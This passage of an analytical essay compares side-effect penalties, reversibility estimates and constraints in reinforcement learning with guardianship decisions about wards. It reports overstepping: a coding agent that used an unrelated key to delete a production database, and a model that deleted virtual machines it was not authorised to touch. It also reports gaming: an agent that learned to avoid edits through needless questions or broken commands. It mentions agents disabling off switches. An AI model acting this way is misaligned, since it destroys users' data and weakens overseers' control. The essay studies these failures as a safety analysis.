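The agent learns from its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. Dividing by the scale, which is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra rewards. Turner and colleagues reasoned that a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including the one the designers should have specified, so the extra goals can be random. On the grid with the box, five random goals were enough.

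The method counts gains as well as losses. If the extra goals in the woman's case are to be in each of the three states, counting gains raises the contraceptive's penalty from 0.033 to 0.067, because the contraceptive state has become easier to reach. Sterilisation's penalty rises from 0.633 to 0.667. Counting gains is meant to help keep the agent under control. An agent that disables its own off switch gains a great deal of future reward on almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues ran five small tests, one of which had an off switch. The full method, with a model for looking ahead, passed all five, while a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch.

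Penalising the size of any change in what is attainable is a sensible precaution against an agent gaining power, but it is awkward for a carer. An implant that lets a deaf child learn to speak changes what is attainable about as much as an accident that deafens a hearing child, so a penalty based only on the size of the change would discourage both. Krakovna and colleagues also noted that penalising every difference can hinder desirable change.

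*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to a much larger test, a game called SafeLife in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid with billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers counted damage to green cells, which the reward did not account for. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from images of the game. The table compares the results with those of an agent that had no penalty.

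| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells to damage | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These are large reductions for so little information about what to protect, but the agent still did a lot of damage. Four or eight extra goals gave worse results than one, which surprised the researchers and suggests that nobody fully understood why the method worked. They also warned that an agent can make serious mistakes during training, before the penalty has shaped its behaviour. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs.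 They adjust the weight as the agent works to keep harmful outcomes near a chosen rate. A guarantee about the long-run rate does little for a ward who has to be permanently injured before the weight is adjusted.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An agent in a new setting has to learn which steps are permanent. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimated this from experience. They took pairs of moments from an agent's past, shuffled each pair, and trained a neural network to predict which moment came first. When one picture shows a whole vase and the other shows it in pieces, the order is easy to predict, which suggests that the break can't be undone. The network can't reliably tell the order of pictures of an open door and a shut one, because a door can be opened and shut repeatedly.

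Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the earlier state. It is 1 for an action the agent can certainly undo and 0 for one it can never undo. The network estimates the probability that the earlier state appears after the later one, given that both appear. They prove that this estimate is at least half the true probability of return under the behaviour that produced the data. An estimate of 0.02 therefore means that the agent, behaving as it did, had at most a 4 per cent chance of returning.

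Proving that no behaviour could return the agent to its earlier state is much harder. If the agent tries every action at least a tenth of the time, an action it could undo in three more steps might have a reversibility estimate as low as 0.1³ ÷ 2, or 0.0005.

This difference would matter with wards because records show what people did, not everything they could have done. Nearly all patients who start puberty blockers go on to further treatment, so their records would contain very few cases of a patient stopping the drug and resuming puberty. A network trained on those records might classify starting the drug as irreversible, even though a patient can stop. Including the patient's age in the records would make the problem worse, because the network could always use age to order the entries, and every treatment would then look permanent.

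Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. The first subtracts a penalty for steps that look hard to reverse. An agent with no other reward learned to balance a pole on a cart for the full 200 steps, since a pole that has started to fall is hard to bring back. The second blocks any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and makes the agent choose again. They tested it on a lawn where grass turns brown when the agent steps on it. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. The network had learned about grass beforehand from recordings of an agent that moved at random. A caretaker AI could similarly learn from medical records instead of by harming its own wards, but earlier patients would still have been harmed by the mistakes in those records.

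Later researchers pursued the same aim with different methods. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent uses a learned estimate of reversibility to decide when to call for a person. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that Grinsztajn's approach looks only a short time ahead and applies one threshold everywhere. It replaces Grinsztajn's network with a running estimate of whether the agent returns to an earlier state within a set number of steps, and adds a way to roll back bad moves. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly tested for unwanted changes after training instead of training against them.

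Another recent refinement, *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), adds the cost of undoing an action. Its example is a shopping agent that can cancel an order before it ships or return the item afterwards. An action is weakly reversible within a budget if some sequence of events could restore the earlier state within that budget. It is strongly reversible if a plan restores that state within the budget whatever happens by chance. A vasectomy is weakly reversible, since surgeons can sometimes reverse it, but not strongly reversible. In vitro fertilisation after a woman's fallopian tubes have been closed may fail any number of times, so its worst-case cost has no limit. Strong reversibility is much closer to what a guardian needs to know, because the ward has to live with whichever outcome occurs.

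### A penalty or a cap

Under any of these penalties, the agent will still give up options if the reward is large enough. In the three-state example with β at 10, a reward of 7 for the extra reliability of sterilisation is enough. Raising β raises the reward needed, but *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that no fixed penalty is safe if the reward has no upper limit. Balogh proves a similar result for a carer with its own goals. A fixed penalty can work if the value of those goals has a known limit. Otherwise the designers need a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the agent compares rewards.

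The alternative is to put the loss of options into a constraint. The agent then solves this problem:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …] ≤ δ

Here E means the expected value, each d is the loss of options at one step, and δ is the cap. Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) defines it the same way, adding a constraint function and a threshold to the usual states, actions and rewards. For a given reward, designers can usually find a penalty weight that leads to much the same behaviour as a cap. But if the reward grows, the old weight may no longer keep the expected loss of options within the cap.

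Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty because a constraint can be too rigid. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, however much someone wants one. The Canadian and English judges disagreed over a similar choice. La Forest imposed a constraint, while the House of Lords preferred to weigh each case. In both settings, the case for a constraint is strongest if whoever does the weighing often gets it wrong, and designers use these methods because they expect the reward to be wrong.

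A cap on the expected loss can make random sterilisation the agent's best policy. Suppose the agent makes one decision for the woman under a cap of 0.1. It may sterilise her with probability *p* and otherwise give her the contraceptive, so long as 0.633*p* + 0.033(1 − *p*) is no more than 0.1. The highest *p* allowed is one in nine. If sterilisation earns more reward, the best policy under the cap is therefore to sterilise one such woman in nine, at random, which no court would accept as a way of respecting her interests.

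Stricter kinds of constraint avoid this. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes some that must hold with certainty at every step, and others that set a budget the agent may never exceed. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the strictest kind, which allows no violation and so amounts to deleting the forbidden actions from the agent's choices. Where the outcome depends partly on chance, designers may have to cap the probability of a violation instead. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a filter for language-model agents that keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome in each task below a chosen ceiling. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would still allow about ten unsafe outcomes in 10,000 tasks.

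### When the cap is too tight

If the cap applies to every decision and is below 0.033, the woman's agent is not allowed to give her the contraceptive either, so it can only do nothing. She may then become pregnant, but the agent's recorded loss is zero because the baseline is also to do nothing.

Too heavy a penalty can also keep an agent from completing its task. In the 2019 tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then no longer pursue any of the extra goals, so finishing incurred the full penalty, λ. The net reward was 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. In SafeLife, a heavy enough penalty made the agent stop moving altogether. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that too high a threshold can keep an agent from learning its task.

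*RLVP* (2026) calls this the inaction trap. In its experiments, agents trained on a penalty alone never completed the task. It recommends always keeping the reward for results, adding credit for meeting requirements, and penalising only actions, never omissions. The last rule makes sense for an agent that is learning to follow procedures, but it would be a mistake for a guardian, since a parent who does nothing about a baby's deafness has also made a choice.

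A cap can also be impossible to meet. If the baseline is the starting state, the nine-year-old will exceed a tight enough cap just by growing up, whatever the agent does. An agent that may act only within the cap then has no permitted action, so it needs a rule for such cases. Balogh's agent chooses among the least harmful actions when none is acceptable, much as a court must when every option will hurt the ward.

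Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, measured how much useful work a cap prevents. The simulation has fifty software agents that buy supplies for a company. Each may spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the company can tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but together they exceeded the company's limit by 2.4 times on average. A shared budget prevented this in all 300 runs. It let through all the routine orders before the alert, but only 14 per cent of the orders in the rush. A larger budget let through more, but the risk of exceeding the company's limit rose once the budget was more than one and a half times that limit.

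How much a cap blocks also depends on whether the agent weighs the loss from each step sensibly. Mohammadi notes that cancelling a draft order and signing a long-term contract cause very different losses, and that treating every step as the worst kind makes a system uselessly cautious. An agent that counted a three-month contraceptive injection as equal to sterilisation would soon reach its cap and be unable to provide ordinary care.

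Each ward would need her own budget, set by someone who knows what she stands to lose by waiting. A company can pool its budget because a dollar lost on one order is much like a dollar lost on another. Losses to different wards are not interchangeable in this way. A carer with one budget for a hundred wards could stay within it by treating ninety-nine of them gently and using everything left over on the last.

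## Coding agents that deleted users' data, and the training against it

Coding agents are relevant here because developers have trained products in everyday use to avoid actions that can't be undone, and have published some of the results. Researchers, by contrast, have mostly tested formal penalties for lost options in games and simulations. Deleting a database still differs from harming a ward, because a database has no interests of its own and the person who loses it is usually a competent adult whom the agent could have asked first.

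Coding agents are language models that write software by running commands on a real computer. They need to be able to delete and overwrite files to do this. A destructive action is one that deletes or overwrites something the user wanted to keep.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that on 24 April 2026 an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. When a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

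The agent needed an access key for this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent then deleted the live customer database, and apparently its backups, with a single command that took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

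The data still existed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups. By Monday, Railway had recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion was therefore reversible, but for three days nobody at PocketOS knew that. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the same command deletes data immediately and permanently. So someone who loses data may be unable to tell whether the loss is permanent, because that can depend on a backup they don't know exists.

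Railway responded by giving customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made with the command the agent used, which had previously taken effect immediately. Customers who deleted a volume on its website already had 48 hours to change their minds. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Crane also wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

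Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab says keys with limited permissions existed but were easy for customers to miss. Either way, Railway's system accepted a valid key as proof of permission, much as Ashley's surgeon accepted a lawyer's letter as a court's approval.

### Written rules

The agent had instructions that should have stopped it from deleting the database. When Crane asked why it had done so, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of files.) It also wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what went on inside the model.

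The rule as quoted also covers only git commands, not deleting a hosted database. A sensible employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to the database.

Developers also write general principles and train their models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for "special caution about potentially destructive actions". It says that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, it also suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working in the meantime or make its choices easy to reverse. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, tells a model that is unsure of a user's aims to err on the side of caution and limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

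Both documents have the model weigh each case instead of following a ban. That is reasonable for software, since programmers often want agents to delete things. But it leaves much to the model's judgment, and the PocketOS agent was a Claude model.

### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

A principle about asking first also doesn't help if the agent misjudges what its command will delete. This seems to be what happened in July 2026, when some users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lost their files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases. They occurred when users had turned on a mode that gave the model full access to the computer, without the sandbox that normally limits which files an agent can change.

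HOME is a setting that records where the user's personal folder is. The model tried to change it for temporary use and accidentally deleted the real folder. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". Two developers had already complained publicly about files they couldn't recover. OpenAI said it would add safeguards, revise its instructions for developers and steer users towards safer modes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a less innocent deletion from the company's own use. An employee had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might have been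 lost.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the models' eagerness to finish the task and their habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. The company reran parts of its employees' coding sessions in simulation, having GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval, though the rates were low for both models. OpenAI suspects the increase is partly due to the newer model's greater persistence, which also helps make it useful.

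A sandbox protects the files outside it from both an agent's slips and its overreach. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can change files only in the current project's folder. AI Beat describes a more flexible sandbox called jai, which a security group at Stanford built after agents had deleted, among other things, fifteen years of someone's family photos. Jai stores changes to the rest of the user's home folder in a separate layer, so the user can discard them. But the agent still needs write access to the project folder, where the user may be working at the same time.

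### Training on conflicting edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. If a user fixes a line in a file that an agent is rewriting, the file no longer matches what the agent last read. The agent could remove the mismatch by restoring its own version, but this would erase the user's fix.

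To train GPT-5.3-Codex not to do this, OpenAI had another model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent received a reward if it got through the task without reverting those edits. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

This reward is much narrower than a penalty for lost options. Developers don't have to list the possible states of the world or choose a baseline, because the training targets one mistake they had already seen. That makes it practical and easy to test. But there is little reason to expect an agent trained only to respect edits in a project folder to hesitate before deleting a database on another company's servers. The method also depends on mistakes happening first, which is a more serious drawback in a hospital, where mistakes often can't be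 repaired as they usually can at a software company.

### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

An agent can avoid every destructive action by doing nothing, so OpenAI reports two scores for its overwriting test. In the test, OpenAI plants user changes and data where the agent is likely to run into them. The first score is how often the agent left these alone, and the second is how often it left them alone and also solved the task. The table gives both scores from the GPT-5.6 System Card and two rows calculated from them. Sol, Terra and Luna are the three GPT-5.6 models.

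| | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided overwriting and solved the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Avoided overwriting but failed the task | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Overwrote something | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was careful in 83 per cent of cases, but in 39 per cent it was careful and still failed. GPT-5.5 looks better in the first row of the table, but the two models are equal in the second. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often by destroying something and less often by leaving the task unsolved. Which kind of failure is worse depends on what the model destroyed.

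The test does not show whether caution caused the failures, because OpenAI chose challenging tasks and the models might have failed many of them even without the planted edits. To find out, one would have to run the same tasks without the edits and compare the success rates. The 17 per cent figure also cannot be generalised to ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke conflicts.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and its successor may not be quite fair either. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. If GPT-5.5 had those instructions in this test, the drop from 0.88 to 0.83 is fairly small given that GPT-5.6 did without them. The smaller models did worse on both scores, so carefulness in this test seems to depend partly on general ability, since an agent has to notice that a change is the user's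 before it can respect it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, in which agents worked in realistic office software such as email and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be done safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0 per cent. When OpenAI also gave the models its confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, the rate fell to 0.0 per cent for all the GPT-5.6 models as well.

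So on this test, telling the older models when to ask worked as well as training a better model. That is encouraging, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. If an agent makes no mistakes in 1,000 tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, an agent doing a million jobs a day would destroy something in about 3,000 of them. The PocketOS agent also had a written rule but did not stop to ask.

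### Questions in place of work

Training can also make an agent ask too many questions. Cursor, which makes the tool PocketOS was using, has its own coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor trains it on the reactions of real users. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, and releases an adjusted version, sometimes within five hours.

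Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it would not be punished for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, and Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward gave it no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall and changed the reward.

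Suppose, for example, that a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If Composer has a 40 per cent chance of getting an edit right, editing has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. If the request was ambiguous, the user's answer may raise the chance to 80 per cent, and the expected reward for editing becomes +0.6. But if the task is hard rather than ambiguous, the answer doesn't raise the chance, and asking again is still better than trying.

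One solution is to penalise unfinished work. If the penalty for leaving the task undone is 0.5, Composer should attempt the edit whenever its chance of success is above 25 per cent. That threshold is sensible for an edit the user can undo with a keystroke. If a bad edit would permanently delete something, and so carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the required chance rises to about 86 per cent. An agent trained this way would ask much more often before permanent steps than before reversible ones, as a good guardian would. Someone still has to choose both penalties, including the 0.5, which represents the harm of waiting.

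Composer also learned to avoid penalties by giving broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid command. In both cases, the training did not penalize the model for failing to act. The same gap in a caretaker AI's training could produce an agent that refers every hard decision to a relative or doctor, keeping its record free of mistakes while the patient waits.

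OpenAI now tests for something similar. It checks whether a monitor, another model that reads the agent's reasoning, can detect when the agent is avoiding a task by asking for permission that nobody requires.

### Reversibility classes

Developers can also put the check outside the model, so that it works even when the model's judgment fails. In Codex, a second model can review commands that would run outside the sandbox and block any it classifies as unsafe. A simpler method is to label each of an agent's tools by whether its effects can be undone, and require approval for those whose effects can't be.

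Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of reversibility and apply them to 536 tools. An action counts as fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Viewing changes to a file | 333 | Act freely |
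| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Saving a version in git | 31 | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | 18 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or unlimited effort | Undoing preparations for a git version | 39 | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Cannot be recovered | Rewriting database records | 115 | Never act without authorisation |

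The labels are hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with help from AI, and then Sufi reviewed a sample. Of the 148 tools he rated, he kept the draft label for 75, moved 67 to a more serious class and moved six to a less serious one. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had labeled restorable, but he gave that label to only two tools.

This doesn't mean that half the labels are wrong. Sufi helped to write the paper, and for 139 of the tools he approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review was hardly independent. Many of the differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or who could reverse it. But a safety system that depends on these labels also depends on those assumptions, and the draft usually made the more optimistic ones.

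Researchers also disagree about what counts as recovery. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar four-class scheme and treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical diagnosis.

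Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what the user now wants, no plan can satisfy the new request. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable model can't solve the problem alone. Developers also have to change the tools, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, or rearrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

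Better labels may not reduce the number of interruptions much. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to records of earlier agent runs to see when it would have asked for approval. Of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without a request, compared with 118 under a crude rule that requires approval for every change. Their system caught the harmful step in all 29 of the attacks they could trace to a particular action, while the crude rule caught 18. That entire advantage came from treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak.

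A person who has to approve something in 85 per cent of jobs will probably stop reading the requests. Approval then becomes a formality, as it was for the German commissions that supported every operation on an intersex child.

### Saved copies and later work

The obvious remedy for a bad edit is to save a copy of the file first. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent change a file, sometimes letting another person edit it afterwards, and then undoing the agent's change in one of three ways. Each combination gave the same result with all four versions of the file they tried.

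| | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's change and keeps the later edit |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

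Restoring the whole copy returns the file to the state it was in before the agent touched it. This fully meets the usual test of reversibility, but a colleague who corrected another paragraph in the meantime loses her work. Similarly, when the researchers removed a table that an agent had created, the database looked as it had at the start, but a record that someone had since added to the table was gone.

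An undo command can even remove the wrong version. In another test, an agent saved a version in git, and a colleague then saved one of her own. The standard command for undoing the latest version removed hers from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

Many formal measures of reversibility in reinforcement learning are based on whether an agent can return to an earlier state. They would miss a problem with shared files, where restoring an earlier version is only desirable if nobody has since made changes worth keeping. Merging helps when the changes are separate, but when they overlap, someone has to decide which to keep because software can't determine which one people want.

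PocketOS must have faced this problem on a larger scale. It had restored the three-month-old copy to keep its customers in business over the weekend, and the customers had been rebuilding their bookings by hand. The Friday database that Railway recovered would have contained the missing three months but none of the weekend's work.

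## AI as carer: proposals and training for human empowerment

Developers train coding agents mainly to avoid damage, but Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants advanced AI to care about people. At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI agent would soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He advised developers to stop trying to dominate AI and give it something like maternal instincts instead. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

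A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed by crying, but it has no say in whether she consents to an operation on it. Most parents who chose early genital surgery or a cochlear implant presumably loved their children, but they still had to work out what was good for them. Hinton's proposal addresses whether AI will want to protect people, but not what permanent changes an AI may make to people for their own good, or who could stop it.

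A mother's authority also ends when her baby grows up, whereas people might never catch up with a much more intelligent AI. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". But a court can remove a child from its mother or dismiss a guardian. Appointing a carer that nobody can dismiss would itself be an irreversible step.

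Hinton sees some of these problems. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. Hinton repeated the mother proposal in Tenerife in October 2026. According to *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026), he also questioned whether the protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code.

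### A conservatorship for everyone

Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural to women. The complaint about the wording is fair, but Hinton could make the same proposal about fathers. Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. An AI might still protect people reliably for other reasons, but in that case human mothers are little evidence that it would. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. This objection is more serious because an AI could keep everyone safe while leaving them nothing to decide.

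In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. It would choose people's jobs and partners better than they could, so refusing its advice would mean accepting a worse life. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, the American arrangement in which a court gives someone else control over an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears was under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule while she kept touring. She was also allegedly forced to have an IUD. Spears was 26 when the conservatorship began and 39 when it ended, so the IUD, like a series of implants, could have had a largely permanent result.

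The comparison works better as a prediction than as a justification. An adult can be competent even if someone else makes better decisions, so a more intelligent AI would have no claim to guardianship over a competent adult, though many adults might hand over their decisions anyway. Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. This seems too strong, because DD's sterilisation overrode her wishes but may well have saved her life.

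Krook's argument about skills is harder to answer. People who stop making decisions may become worse at making them. Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The workers assessed their own thinking, and the survey can't show whether the confidence or the lower level of critical thinking came first. But if Krook is right, an AI guardian could cause the incapacity that seems to justify its power, and people might eventually lack the skills to take back control.

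The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger human enfeeblement. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that the main loss is the capacity to care about things, which he divides into four skills: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and keeping commitments with other people. If an AI writes a man's apology to his sister, the letter may be better, but he loses practice at working out what he is sorry for. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Rousse argues that a good carer supports the other person's developing agency rather than aiming at a fixed result.

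This suggests judging an AI mother by whether the people in its care can do more for themselves than they could a year earlier. DE's carers failed that test when their supervision ended his travelling alone. For a man with dementia, the test would have to be whether he keeps his abilities longer than he otherwise would. But Rousse also accepts Brian Christian's point that carers often act against someone's immediate preferences for their overall good. The officials who sterilised Carrie Buck could have given the same justification. Rousse adds that ethical care must respect autonomy and remain accountable, but does not settle how far an AI may go in overruling someone.

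Ordinary chatbots may already weaken people's control over their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale evidence that real conversations with AI assistants carry a meaningful potential for disempowerment. It warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may undermine those users in the long term. To train an assistant to increase a person's control instead, developers need a way to measure it.

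### Counting outcomes in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = the maximum of H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

Here *A* is the person's action and *S* is the state some steps later. H(*S*) is the uncertainty about that state in bits, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, no uncertainty remains, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results.

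Suppose a man with dementia can go to any of eight rooms. His empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a carer locks a door and leaves him only his bedroom and bathroom, his empowerment falls to 1 bit. Unlike relative reachability, empowerment counts the lock as a loss, because the man can't open it himself. Unreliable help also lowers empowerment. If he has one button for tea and one for a nurse, and the staff confuse them one time in ten, the buttons give him 0.53 bits instead of 1, and if nobody answers, they give him 0.

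A carer that aims to empower its ward doesn't need to know the ward's preferences, which is useful when the ward can't explain them. It also doesn't need to compare actions with a baseline of doing nothing, so it can count the harm of waiting. A deaf baby who misses the years for learning language will be able to bring about fewer outcomes at twenty. But the calculation has to cover those twenty years to include this loss, and experiments often cover only a few steps.

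Empowerment's main weakness is that it counts every outcome equally. Suppose the man's eight possible outcomes are an afternoon in the garden, an afternoon in the kitchen, and six different injuries. A carer who covers the hot pipes and blocks the cellar stairs removes only the injuries, yet the man's empowerment still falls from 3 bits to 1. Feinberg's open future had a similar problem.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

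Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They wanted it to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The training works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is what the assistant will see.
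2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that actually came next, one small piece at a time, and multiply the probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation.

With a threshold of 0.8 and a 95 per cent chance for each piece, for example, the assistant would learn to suggest four pieces, since 0.95⁴ is 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. The reasoning is that a programmer's next piece of text can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about that piece, so typing something predictable gives her little influence, and she loses little if the assistant types it for her. The method needs no ratings from users, and it uses predictability as a stand-in for empowerment instead of measuring empowerment directly.

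Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant on another language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They then had a model play the programmer on 554 new problems. On average, it solved nearly three times as many with this assistant as with one that had learned to copy a stretch of text regardless of how predictable it was.

They also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The comparison assistant was an untrained model with a length limit on its suggestions.

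| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly liked the quieter assistant, but perhaps mostly because it was quieter. They rated its suggestions more relevant 61 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance in a group of 18. The study used a much looser threshold than the simulation, about 0.06 instead of 0.8, so this assistant had learned to make suggestions well beyond the obvious. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems, and their results don't show that anyone became a better programmer.

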